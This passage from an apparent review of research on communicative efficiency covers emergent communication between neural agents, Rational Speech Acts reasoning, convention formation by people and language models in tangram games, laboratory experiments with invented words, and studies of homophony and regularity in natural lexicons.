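It is less clear how early understanding favours short distances. A hearer with perfect memory would benefit most from hearing informative words first. The short phrase is a single noun chosen from ten, while most words in the long phrase have only three or four alternatives. Such a hearer should prefer the short phrase first in both languages, but speakers in the verb-last language did the opposite. Perhaps these hearers have trouble connecting a verb with a noun they heard several words earlier. Zhang and colleagues got this result only with the simplest type of recurrent network. Gated networks, which retain earlier input better, didn't learn to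 communicate reliably with an impatient hearer, so the experiment couldn't show whether better memory would remove the preference.

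## Neural agents that share a context with the hearer

In the simulations of case marking, agents used fewer markers where the nouns alone showed who did what. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argue that any efficient language leaves out whatever the hearer can learn from the context, so its words look ambiguous out of context. They conclude that ambiguity is a sign that language is well designed for communication, whereas the linguist Noam Chomsky had cited it as a sign of the opposite.

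### What the context already supplies

A hearer who ignores the context C starts with an uncertainty of H(R) about the meaning, while a hearer who uses it starts with H(R|C). If the context is informative, H(R|C) is smaller, so a message needs to carry only H(R|C) bits, which is too few to remove all the uncertainty of a hearer without the context. For a hearer on a road that runs either north–south or east–west, H(R) is 2 bits and H(R|C) is 1 bit. With a separate word for each direction, half of the information in the message would identify the kind of road, which the hearer can already see.

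A second argument is that ambiguity saves effort. A "run" in a stocking and a "run" in baseball seldom come up in the same conversation. Suppose a language has a separate word for each, speakers use both equally often, and one word takes 1 unit of effort and the other 3. If the easy word covers both meanings, the average effort falls from 2 units to 1, and the context prevents confusion. Piantadosi and colleagues regard short, frequent words as easy for both speaker and hearer, so they describe the trade-off as one between clarity and ease, not between the hearer and the speaker.

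The second argument predicts that easy words have more meanings. In English, German and Dutch, Piantadosi and colleagues found that shorter and more frequent word forms had more meanings, even when they controlled for the other factors they measured. Chance may explain part of this pattern, because a language has few possible short forms and unrelated words are therefore more likely to share one.

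Both arguments assume that using the context takes the hearer little effort. Piantadosi and colleagues borrow this assumption from the linguist Stephen Levinson, who wrote that "inference is cheap, articulation expensive". They concede that hearers have to work out the meaning and sometimes fail, but believe that real confusion is rare. In an experiment they cite, people said "small bat" when a large bat was also present, but were much less likely to say "baseball bat" when the other bat was an animal. In their view, ambiguity causes too little trouble for speakers to bother avoiding it. But the context in that experiment didn't show which bat the speaker meant, so the result fits equally well with speakers who overlook the ambiguity and leave the hearer to resolve it.

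If using the context has a cost, as in Mühlenbernd's signalling game, ambiguity is more efficient only when extra words cost more than checking the context.

### When the speaker has to see the context too

On the two roads, a speaker doesn't need to see the road, because each direction belongs to only one of them. Suppose instead that the hearer stands at a junction where any two of the four directions may be open. A speaker who can't see the junction needs four words, since the hearer may have to choose between any two directions, but one who can see it needs only two. "Bim" can mean the first open direction, counting clockwise from north, and "dop" the second.

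| Direction | Word |
|---|---|
| North | always "bim" |
| East | "dop" if north is open, otherwise "bim" |
| South | "bim" if west is open, otherwise "dop" |
| West | always "dop" |

The hearer always understands, but someone who couldn't see the junctions would find the language confusing. Each word covers three directions, and east and south each have two words. The speaker creates synonymy as well as ambiguity by adapting to the context.

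*The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization* (Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues, 2026) compares neural speakers that can see the context with speakers that can't. The agents play a concept-level reference game, in which the speaker describes a category instead of a single object. *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021) introduced a similar game, in which the two players see different examples of the same concept.

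The objects have three to five attributes, each with four to 16 possible values. A concept fixes some attributes and leaves the others free. For example, "blue" fixes one attribute and "small blue circle" fixes three. The speaker sees ten objects that fit the concept. The hearer sees ten targets, which also fit the concept but may not be the same objects, mixed with ten distractors. It has to pick out the targets. Distractors may differ from the targets in every fixed attribute or in only one.

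The hearer sees distractors in both conditions. The speaker sees only the targets in one condition, while in the other it also sees ten distractors, which differ from the targets in the same attributes as the hearer's distractors do. Training rewards correct choices and penalises long messages in both conditions.

When Kobrock and colleagues tested the agents on new concepts, speakers who saw the context used much shorter messages than speakers who saw only the targets. With context, messages averaged 3.6 symbols for the most general concepts and 3.9 for the most specific, compared with 10.5 and 17.2 without it. Both groups faced a length penalty, which had shortened messages in earlier experiments without shared context, so the penalty alone can't explain the difference.

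The shorter messages seem to convey only what the hearer needs. In one example, where the target can be read as a "small blue circle", the speaker conveyed the size when the distractors were blue circles of another size, and the colour when they were small circles of another colour. A speaker who can't see the distractors has to describe all three attributes in case the hearer needs them.

### Whom the language suits

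Kobrock and colleagues use two scores to judge which party a language suits. In the notation used for the least-effort models, they are

effectiveness = 1 − H(R|S)/H(R),

consistency = 1 − H(S|R)/H(S).

Effectiveness is 1 if each message has only one meaning, which makes interpretation easy. Consistency is 1 if each meaning has only one message, which makes the speaker's choice easy. The table gives averages over five runs, and accuracy is measured on concepts held out from training. The label (3,4) means three attributes with four values each.

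| Dataset | Accuracy, targets only | Accuracy, with context | Effectiveness, targets only | Effectiveness, with context | Consistency, targets only | Consistency, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,4) | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| (3,8) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| (3,16) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| (4,4) | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
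| (4,8) | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| (5,4) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Without context, effectiveness is mostly higher than consistency, so Kobrock and colleagues conclude that these languages suit the hearer. With context, consistency is higher, and they conclude that the languages suit the speaker and place more of the burden on the hearer.

However, both scores fell when speakers could see the context. Taken separately, the scores would suggest that context made the language worse for both speaker and hearer. The conclusion about whom the language favours depends entirely on which score is higher.

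The language for the junctions shows the same pattern. Effectiveness and consistency are both 1 with four words, but they fall to 0.27 and 0.54 with only "bim" and "dop", although the speaker has half as many words to remember and the hearer never makes a mistake.

If I is the mutual information between messages and meanings, effectiveness equals I/H(R) and consistency equals I/H(S). Consistency is therefore higher than effectiveness exactly when H(S) is smaller than H(R), meaning that the speaker's messages are less varied than the concepts. H(S) is also the usual measure of speaker cost, so the comparison gives some information about the speaker.

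The ratio of the two scores equals H(S)/H(R). For the (4,4) dataset, this ratio falls from about 1.26 without context to 0.64 with it, so the speaker's cost roughly halves. The uncertainty about which message a speaker will use for a given concept, H(S|R), also falls, from about 0.29 to 0.20 times H(R). Consistency falls only because the formula divides this uncertainty by H(S), which has fallen even more.

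The evidence is less clear for the languages that emerged without context. In the (3,16) dataset, consistency is higher than effectiveness even though the speaker saw only the targets, so by the same rule this language suits the speaker. This difference may be due to chance, because scores varied by 0.07 to 0.10 between runs. The differences in the (4,8) and (5,4) datasets are also small compared with this variation, so the language that emerged without context clearly favours the hearer in only three of the six datasets, whereas the language that emerged with context favours the speaker in all six.

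On new concepts in the (4,4) dataset, speakers with context had a lower H(S) than speakers without it, even though they used more distinct messages (about 822, compared with 737). Their H(S) was lower because they used a few messages very often and many others rarely.

Context also probably did not make the hearer's task harder. Effectiveness measures how well someone could identify the concept from the message alone, but the hearer was also given the objects. With context-aware speakers, the hearer received shorter messages and made fewer mistakes. Its network compares the message with each object separately, so an ambiguous message takes no more computation than a precise one. If the message means "blue", the hearer can pick the blue objects, whether the full concept was "small blue circle" or "large blue square".

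Kobrock and colleagues suggest that context leads to ambiguity because inference takes less effort than explicit description. But inference takes no effort in their model, so the results can't show how much it takes for people. They acknowledge that the simulations provide no evidence about the hearer's processing effort. With no such effort in the model, the language that emerges in context serves both speaker and hearer.

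### Reasoning about the hearer

The speakers described so far learned which messages worked. A speaker can also predict how the hearer will interpret each message and choose accordingly. The Rational Speech Acts model (RSA), which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, describes this reasoning.

The model starts with a literal hearer, who picks at random among the objects that fit the description. The speaker then chooses the message with the highest utility:

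utility = log *p*(target | message) − cost of the message,

where *p* is the probability that the literal hearer picks the target. Suppose the target is a blue circle and the other objects are a red circle and a green circle. The table uses natural logarithms and a price of 1 per word.

| Description | Chance that the literal hearer is right | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| "circle" | 1 in 3 | −2.10 |
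| "blue" | certain | −1 |
| "blue circle" | certain | −2 |

Suppose the target is a blue circle, and the scene contains another circle but nothing else blue. "Circle" would leave the hearer guessing, and "blue circle" includes a word the hearer doesn't need, so the speaker says "blue". *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar comparison into its speakers, which favour the symbol that fits the target much better than it fits anything else in the scene. Each message is a single symbol and has no cost.

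Kobrock and colleagues added RSA after training, when the languages already existed. The speaker took every message that had occurred in training, tested it on an internal copy of the trained hearer, and chose the one with the highest utility after subtracting 1 per symbol. Speakers from both conditions could now see distractors. The table shows the results on new concepts before and after this change.

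| Dataset | Accuracy, language without context | Accuracy, language with context | Different messages, language without context | Different messages, language with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,4) | 0.79 → 0.87 | 0.93 → 0.96 | 100 → 52 | 154 → 42 |
| (3,8) | 0.87 → 0.82 | 0.97 → 0.99 | 517 → 380 | 902 → 155 |
| (3,16) | 0.95 → 0.72 | 0.96 → 0.95 | 25 → 56 | 40 → 39 |
| (4,4) | 0.88 → 0.75 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 737 → 265 | 822 → 156 |
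| (4,8) | 0.89 → 0.66 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 42 → 79 | 66 → 54 |
| (5,4) | 0.88 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 44 → 53 | 83 → 51 |

RSA made messages shorter in both kinds of language, as expected with a penalty on length. But only the languages that had emerged in context became more economical without losing accuracy. In the others, accuracy fell in five of the six datasets, and the number of different messages rose in three.

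Kobrock and colleagues suggest that RSA depends on mechanisms that emerge when agents develop a language in context. In their examples, speakers with context already had messages for single attributes, and some of these were synonyms that differed only in length. One speaker used both "1,1,1,1" and "1,1,1" for the colour blue. When it used RSA, it replaced both with "1,1", which saved the speaker effort without making the message harder to understand.

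Speakers without context had learned to give full descriptions, so their hearers had little practice in identifying small blue circles from a message about size alone. In one case, the distractors were blue circles of another size, so the speaker only had to convey "small". With RSA, it chose a message that had meant "small red" in training. The internal hearer evidently gave this message a good score, but the wrong colour could mislead the actual hearer.

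The penalty on length may have increased the loss. If saying "blue" took three words in the example above, its utility would be −3, so the speaker would choose "circle" and the hearer would have to guess. Languages without context had much longer messages, so the same penalty per symbol gave their speakers a stronger reason to choose shorter, less clear messages. Repeating the test without the penalty would show how much of the loss it caused.

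### Shared history as context

Kobrock and colleagues' agents don't remember earlier rounds, but when people talk repeatedly about the same things, their past exchanges become a context that only they share. Someone might first say an abstract shape looks like "an amber-orange colored dinosaur" and later just call it "the dinosaur". Psychologists call a temporary agreement like this between two partners a conceptual pact.

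Large language models do not necessarily shorten their descriptions in this way. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people with pairs of GPT-5 agents in a game with tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes. By the middle of a session, people used about half as many content words per round as at the start. Near the end they used only about 30% as many, while the agents still used about 90%. The agents identified the right shape in 95% of rounds, but they used about 59 words or word fragments per turn, compared with seven for people. The game did not penalise extra words, so the agents had little reason to be brief.

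Wang and colleagues also tested whether the agents adapted their wording to their partners. For comparison, they created artificial pairs by matching rounds from different pairs that had described the same shape at a similar stage. People shared far more vocabulary with their real partners than with the artificial ones. The agents' vocabulary overlapped almost completely in both cases, so their similar wording did not depend on a shared history. Long descriptions make some overlap almost inevitable, but the lack of a penalty for using more words doesn't explain why the agents shared no more vocabulary with real partners than with artificial ones.

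Vaduguru and colleagues trained a model to prefer the shortest description that a simulated hearer understood. Their rule compares only descriptions of the same image at the same point in the game, so it never directly rewards a speaker for using fewer words than before. But the history of the game affects which descriptions succeed. At the first mention, a short label may fail, so the rule favours a longer description. Once the hearer has seen which image that description referred to, part of it may be enough, and the rule favours the shorter version.

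Besides photographs, Vaduguru and colleagues tested tangrams, which have no standard names. In each game, a person had to identify four images five times each from the model's descriptions. Over a game with tangrams, descriptions became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. In one game, the model dropped the detail "with triangle tail" after the first mentions, and the person still chose correctly. In a game with photographs, the model stopped mentioning kites because two of the images showed them.

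People responded faster to this model than to the one trained only for success, probably mainly because its descriptions were shorter. The success-only model also gave hearers familiar words, but it repeated whole descriptions without shortening them. Timing started when the description appeared, so response times include reading, and some of the gain may come from having less to read. But if the shorter descriptions had been much harder to interpret, people would have lost that time working out what they meant.

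Familiar wording also seems to help. Of 30 human speakers who described photographs, 21 settled on consistent wording and nine kept using new and longer descriptions. Hearers took longer to respond to those nine. When a label is familiar, the hearer doesn't have to match a new description with each image, so shared history can make a short message easier for both speaker and hearer.

The benefit to hearers had limits. People who played with photographs expressed no clear preference for the model trained on both goals. In tests with a simulated hearer and photographs, a model trained only for brevity did little better than chance. Its messages were short from the start, before any shared history could make up for the missing detail.

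Human examples and explicit instructions can also make a model brief, without a message cost in training. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports improvements from training on examples of people shortening their expressions, though the models still did worse than people. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026), GPT-5.5 stayed verbose when asked to be informative but concise. When told to shorten and reuse its descriptions, it did shorten them and remained accurate.

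But brevity doesn't guarantee that a human hearer will understand. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs describe ten tangrams five times each, taking turns as speaker and hearer. Pairs of people shortened their descriptions from 20 words to six, and their accuracy rose from 81% to 93%. Pairs of GPT-5 agents barely shortened theirs, from 58 words to 56, but their accuracy rose from 56% to 99%. Mixed pairs still used about 30 words at the end and were right only about 70% of the time.

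Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use short descriptions and analogies, as people do. Mixed pairs of a person and the model used about as few words as pairs of people, and their accuracy improved but remained well below that of human pairs. Pairs of two copies of the model with the same instructions were both brief and highly accurate. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting the shapes, as well as a shared history.

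A short label may not help other hearers either. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) notes that an expression two partners have settled on can slow down or confuse someone else. A newcomer who hears "the dinosaur" has to work out which shape looks like one, and the speaker may have to return to a longer description.

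## People in laboratory games and the vocabularies of natural languages

In the games with photographs and tangrams, the speaker, whether a person or a trained model, could shorten every description because English has more than enough short phrases for ten pictures. But a whole lexicon has too few short words for all its meanings. Experiments with tiny invented languages recreate this shortage, and studies of real vocabularies look for its effects.

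### Two objects and one short name

Kanwal, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort*, tested whether people would give a short word to the more frequent of two meanings, as the law of abbreviation predicts. They taught 124 people names for two plant-like alien objects. One object appeared 24 times in training and the other eight times. Each had its own long name, "zopekil" or "zopudon", and they shared the short name "zop". Each object appeared with its long name half the time and with "zop" the other half.

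They then named the objects in one of four conditions. In the condition with pressure for both speed and accuracy, they played in pairs and took turns as speaker and hearer. The speaker chose a name and held down the mouse button while its letters appeared 1.2 seconds apart. Pairs competed for a bonus by being fast and making few mistakes. In the accuracy-only condition, pairs played the same game, but names arrived instantly. In the speed-only condition, people sent names letter by letter without a hearer. The last condition had neither a hearer nor a delay.

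Each speaker in the paired games named the frequent object 24 times and the rare one 8 times. The table shows what four possible codes would cost when names are sent letter by letter.

| Name for frequent object | Name for rare object | Speaker's total sending time | Hearer's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Long | 269 seconds | 100% |
| Short | Long | 154 seconds | 100% |
| Long | Short | 230 seconds | 100% |
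| Short | Short | 115 seconds | 75% |

The code in the second row is the efficient one. It saves the speaker almost two minutes compared with using only long names, and a hearer who knows the code never makes a mistake. The entropy of words, which ignores length, is the same for all three unambiguous codes and so doesn't capture this saving.

People's choices depended strongly on the condition. The percentages below come from the regression that Kanwal and colleagues fitted to data from the second half of the game, and they describe a typical participant.

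| Pressure | Short name for frequent object | Short name for rare object |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and accuracy | 89% | 13% |
| Accuracy only | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| Speed only | 98% | 98% |
| Neither | 30% | 10% |

The efficient code appeared reliably only under both pressures. With neither pressure, people mostly avoided "zop", and nobody used it for both objects. They seem to have disliked ambiguity from the start, like the pairs in the experiment on ambiguous signals who preferred a separate signal for each predator.

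Repetition alone doesn't explain the efficient code. If people shortened whatever they named often, both names should have become shorter as the game went on. In the condition with both pressures, the average name for the frequent object did become shorter, but that for the rare object stayed about the same length. Once "zop" stood for one object, using it for the other risked confusion, so people kept the other object's long name.

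Players in the experiment switched roles after every turn and competed for the bonus as a pair, so a speaker who saved time by confusing the hearer also hurt their own chances of winning it. Most people in this setup found a code that suited both parties. The experiment doesn't show which party the code would favour if speaker and hearer had separate costs.

It is also unclear whether the words changed meaning. In a survey after the game, one participant wrote that "the small round object was Zop", while others described "zop" as a convenient shortening of the long name. Kanwal and colleagues think such a shortening can be the first step towards a new word. English speakers once clipped "omnibus" to "bus", and few now think of the longer word.

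### Why some people missed the efficient code

About 14 of the 40 people under both pressures settled on the reverse code or some other inefficient one. Which object they had to name first made little difference. Kanwal and colleagues suggest that a pair sometimes happened to use "zop" successfully for the rare object and then found it too risky to switch. In Jäger's signalling games, too, using the signal that takes less effort for the rare event is inefficient but stable.

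In *Brief at the risk of being misunderstood*, Brochhagen (2021) reanalysed the 1,280 choices that these 40 people made as speakers, using a model in which the speaker doesn't know which object the hearer expects. "Zop" is worth sending only if the speaker is confident enough that the hearer will pick the right object. Each use of it gives the speaker evidence about what the hearer expects.

If being understood is worth 1 in the model, a long name costs 0.3 and "zop" costs three sevenths of that, or about 0.13. A long name is always understood, so it is worth 0.7, and "zop" is worth more only if the speaker can be at least 83% confident that the hearer will interpret it correctly. A hearer who relied on the frequencies in training would take "zop" to mean the frequent object only 75% of the time. Frequency therefore favours "zop" as a name for that object, but the speaker still needs some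 successes with it before it becomes the better choice.

The best-fitting version gave each person different beliefs that varied around a shared average. On average, people began with only a weak belief that their partner expected the frequent object. Over time, partners' beliefs became more alike and more certain, but different pairs moved in different directions. Some people always used "zop" for the rare object, and some never used it at all. The model's typical prediction error was 0.32, about half the 0.63 that results from assuming everyone used "zop" for the frequent object and for no other.

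This is a plausible account of how a population can follow the law of abbreviation while many of its members don't. But Brochhagen inferred people's beliefs from their choices rather than measuring them separately. Asking participants what they thought "zop" would mean to their partner would be a more direct test. The model also explains little about the people who failed most often, and five speakers accounted for more than half of the failures.

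### Easy sounds and similar words

Speakers can also save effort by reusing familiar sounds. People generally pronounce a word faster and more accurately if it resembles many other words, but hearers find it harder to tell such a word apart from the others. Words in real languages are more alike than the languages' sound rules require. In *The lexicon adapts to competing communicative pressures*, Keogh, Culbertson and Kirby (2026) asked whether a compromise between speakers and hearers could explain this.

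They began with a simulation in which two agents exchanged words for 20 meanings. Each word had eight letters, and at the start two randomly chosen words differed in an average of 7.54 of them. Speakers tended to retrieve words with common letter sequences and, when they made errors, to replace uncommon letters with common ones. Hearers chose the meaning whose remembered words were most similar to what they heard. After each success, both agents stored the word they had just used.

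When hearers already knew the intended meaning, speakers' preference for common sequences made the words more alike, often until only one remained. When hearers had to work out the meaning and speakers had no such preference, the words stayed about as different as they were at the start. With both pressures, the words became more alike but stopped converging while hearers could still tell them apart reasonably well. The speakers' preference was built into the simulation, so the results show what such a preference would lead to, not that people have one.

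Keogh and colleagues then tested 90 pairs of people, 30 in each of three conditions. The language had two similar words, "zun" and "zan", and two distinctive ones, "mig" and "tep". Participants learned one word of each type for each of two objects, a compass and a lightbulb. One object appeared three times as often as the other.

To make speaking difficult, the researchers had speakers type on a screen where the letters of "zun" and "zan" were large and always in the same place, while the other letters were small and moved around. To make listening difficult, they showed hearers only a word's first letter. An "m" or a "t" identified the object, but a "z" could stand for "zun" or "zan".

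Most pairs used the similar words for both objects when only speaking was difficult, and the distinctive words when only listening was difficult. People thus reused easy letters when this did not make the hearer's task harder, and used distinctive words when the hearer needed them and typing them was no harder.

When both tasks were difficult, the efficient code would have been a similar word for the frequent object and a distinctive word for the rare one. Some pairs used this code, but others used only similar words or only distinctive ones. In some pairs, one partner chose ease while the other chose clarity. The predicted effect of frequency was not statistically significant, and partners' codes matched less closely than in the other conditions.

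Many speakers may not have realised that their partner had a problem. A few participants reported that their partner was sending only single letters, but they apparently didn't realise that their own words arrived the same way. In the "zop" experiment, by contrast, everyone knew from training that the short name was ambiguous. A speaker who doesn't know about a hearer's cost has no reason to take it into account, even when both want to succeed.

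A follow-up with 28 pairs made the distinctive words harder to type and more closely related to the similar ones. People used the easy words more often overall. The follow-up alone showed an effect of frequency in the predicted direction, but Keogh and colleagues found no clear effect when they combined the two experiments. The tendency for frequent words to be more alike is also weak in real languages, so this isn't a serious mismatch. The simulation also produced only a subtle difference between frequent and rare words under its basic assumptions.

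### Growing more precise without paying for it

*Cultural Evolution of Precise and Agreed-Upon Semantic Conventions* (Morin, Müller and colleagues, 2022) followed players of an app called the Color Game for 11 months. The speaker had to use black-and-white symbols, such as a butterfly or a blade of grass, to direct the hearer to one of four colours. The game had 35 symbols and 32 colours in total, and players could choose their partners. Players learned how many rounds out of ten had succeeded, but not which ones.

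The full dataset contains 347,606 rounds, and the main analysis covers 209 speakers. For each speaker and symbol, Morin and colleagues measured how unpredictable the intended colour was and how much of the colour circle the symbol covered. Players became slightly more precise with experience. The estimated drop in imprecision was less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even over the longest playing careers.

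The most popular symbols had the broadest meanings. The researchers had expected precise symbols to become popular because players would copy precise uses from one another. Instead, players made their own usage more precise without copying what they saw most often.

This added precision didn't clearly help hearers. Morin and colleagues compared hearers' earlier choices for a symbol with the colour it next stood for, and found no clear improvement over time. Hearers met different speakers with different habits, and a precise habit helps only a hearer who shares it. If one player uses the butterfly only for blue and another only for orange, they will misunderstand each other more badly than two players who use it loosely for many colours. Players agreed more often on precise symbols, but also had their strongest disagreements over them.

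All the symbols took equally little effort to produce, so speakers saved no effort by choosing one over another. Yet the symbols they used most had the broadest meanings. Morin and colleagues think this may be because speakers could combine several vague symbols into a precise message. A simpler possibility is that all colours came up equally often, like the meanings in the least-effort model, so a symbol that covered more colours could be used more often without saving the speaker any effort.

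### Whom the meaning-frequency law serves

Zipf found the same pattern in words. According to his meaning-frequency law, more frequent words tend to have more meanings. He saw it as another compromise between speakers and hearers, but the law doesn't show how far the compromise favours either side. Speakers might prefer common words to have even more meanings, and hearers might prefer fewer.

Trott and Bergen (*Languages are efficient, but for whom?*, 2022) therefore asked how many meanings frequent words would have if neither speakers' nor hearers' interests affected how meanings vary with frequency. They studied homophones, words that sound the same but have different meanings, such as "steak" and "stake".

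Trott and Bergen's baseline relies on how common different sequences of sounds are in a language. They trained a statistical model on each language's vocabulary to estimate how probable each word's sounds were. They then redistributed the meanings of all words with the same number of syllables among those words, in proportion to these probabilities. They regard this as neutral because common sound sequences help both speakers to produce words and hearers to recognise them.

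The sound shared by "steak" and "stake", for example, has three entries in the English database, and so two homophones beyond the first entry. One-syllable English words have 7,706 meanings in total, and the baseline gives this sound a share of about 0.0009, or 6.94 meanings, which would make 5.94 homophones. The actual number is 3.94 lower.

Trott and Bergen repeated this calculation for every word in six languages. If the lexicon favoured speakers, frequent words should have more homophones than the baseline predicts, and the gap should grow with frequency. If it favoured hearers, frequent words should have fewer than the baseline predicts. The last column shows how the difference between the real and predicted numbers of homophones changes when a word is ten times as frequent, after adjusting for its length and sound probability.

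| Language | Distinct word forms | Change in homophones relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 65,260 | −1.85 |
| Japanese | 40,449 | −1.73 |
| German | 50,435 | −1.28 |
| English | 35,107 | −0.49 |
| French | 37,278 | −0.45 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 41,009 | −0.28 |

The effect was statistically significant in all six languages, though it was more than six times as large in Dutch as in Mandarin. Frequent words have more homophones than rare words, consistent with Zipf's law, but the increase is smaller than expected from sound patterns alone. Trott and Bergen conclude that the pressure to spare hearers frequent disambiguation is stronger than the pressure to let speakers reuse frequent words.

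Hearers' interests could shape a lexicon without speakers deliberately considering them. Trott and Bergen propose that when a hearer misunderstands an ambiguous word, the speaker has to try again with another, and after enough such repairs, speakers may start with the clearer word out of habit. A lexicon with few homophones could therefore save speakers work too.

Another test gave the hearer-centred reading less support. A homophone should be harder to interpret when its meanings are equally common than when one is dominant. If difficulty for hearers keeps homophones rare, words with evenly balanced meanings should be especially far below the baseline. Trott and Bergen found this in German and Mandarin but not in the other three languages they tested. They suggest that the important factor is how well context separates the meanings, which they didn't measure.

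### How much depends on the baseline

Part of this result could come from the baseline, which can give a word less than one meaning, although every real word has at least one. For example, if four meanings are divided between two words and the baseline gives 90% of them to the more probable word, that word should have 3.6 meanings and the other 0.4. In a real lexicon, the other word must have at least one meaning, so the more probable word can have no more than three. It therefore falls below the baseline even if hearers have no influence.

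Frequent words also tend to have more probable sounds, so they could look as if they avoid homophones. The regression adjusts for sound probability, but it assumes a linear relationship with a word's average improbability per sound, and the baseline isn't linear on that scale. Some of the effect may therefore remain. However, Trott and Bergen got similar results with a different model of sound patterns. An analysis in which they assigned whole numbers of meanings also found less effort for hearers and more for speakers in real lexicons than in the baseline. A baseline that first gave every word one meaning and then distributed only the remaining meanings would test the objection directly.

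Another possible bias works against their conclusion, which makes the result more convincing. They usually calculated a word's frequency by summing the frequencies of all its homophones, so having many homophones in itself raises a word's frequency. This should make frequent words look more ambiguous, not less.

The study also provides little evidence about related meanings, such as a person's mouth and the mouth of a river. People often learn and process words with related senses more easily than homophones, so hearers may welcome this kind of ambiguity. Related senses and homophones are hard to separate in practice. The databases list "water" the noun and "water" the verb as different entries, so some of the study's homophones have closely related meanings. Trott and Bergen didn't count finer differences in sense because dictionaries disagree on where one sense ends and another begins.

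Keogh and colleagues discuss how avoiding homophones might explain why words resemble each other. If speakers favour common sounds but exact homophones are avoided, the language will end up with many words that are nearly the same. Consistent with this, Trott and Bergen found that words with many close neighbours (as "bat" is to "cat") had fewer homophones than the baseline predicts. But the neighbours could also be the cause, since it may be harder to add a meaning to a word that is already easy to confuse with others. The simulation by Keogh and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because it treats homophones as extremely similar words.

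### Regular forms

A language can also become simpler without removing words or merging meanings. Turkish has four pronouns for "I", "we" and the two kinds of "you".

| Person | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| First | ben | biz |
| Second | sen | siz |

In the Turkish pronouns "sen" (singular "you") and "siz" (plural "you"), the first letter shows the person and the ending shows the number. English is simpler in another sense, since "you" covers both, but the hearer then has to work out whether the speaker means one person or several. Turkish keeps the distinction, and its regular forms make it easier to learn.

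Measures that treat each word as an indivisible unit do not capture this advantage. If "sen" and "siz" changed places, each pronoun would still have one meaning and speakers would express each meaning as often as before, so neither H(S) nor the remaining uncertainty would change. But the ending "-en" would now be singular in the first person and plural in the second, and a learner would have to memorise the exception.

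Osmelak, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Systematicity between Forms and Meanings across Languages Supports Efficient Communication*, measured a system's complexity by how hard it is to learn. They trained a neural network to take a meaning, such as "second person plural", and spell the correct form letter by letter. The complexity score was the network's average error over 50 rounds of training, with frequent meanings counting more. A regular system scores low because learning one form helps the network predict others. Accuracy was how closely a hearer could recover the intended meaning, with partial credit for a similar one.

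The researchers applied this to verb endings and pronouns, including basic pronoun systems from 561 languages. They compared each real system with versions with rearranged forms. Some rearrangements only swapped forms between meanings, as in the Turkish example, and left accuracy unchanged. The real system was easier to learn than 78% of these versions for verbs, 89% for detailed pronoun systems and 66% for basic ones. The older measure, which ignores spelling, couldn't distinguish any of them from the real system.

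These figures support the view that regularity can simplify a language without making it less accurate. They don't show that real languages are as simple as possible, since Osmelak and colleagues compared them only with rearrangements of their own forms. About a third of the altered basic pronoun systems were at least as easy to learn as the real ones. It is also unclear how closely the network's difficulties match a child's.

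Other rearrangements changed which meanings shared a form. Systems were generally easier to learn when the shared form covered similar meanings. The correlation between complexity and unnatural groupings was 0.88 for verbs and 0.82 for detailed pronouns, but only 0.36 for basic pronouns. Grouping similar meanings also makes a hearer's wrong guesses less serious. A hearer who can't tell whether "you" is singular or plural still knows that the speaker isn't talking about someone else.

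The accuracy measure assumes, however, that the hearer catches the whole word. In a noisy room, someone who hears only the "s" of "sen" or "siz" can tell that the pronoun is second person but not whether it is singular or plural, much as a player who saw only a "z" couldn't tell "zun" from "zan". Four unrelated pronouns with different first letters would be harder to learn, but a hearer could tell them apart by the first letter alone.
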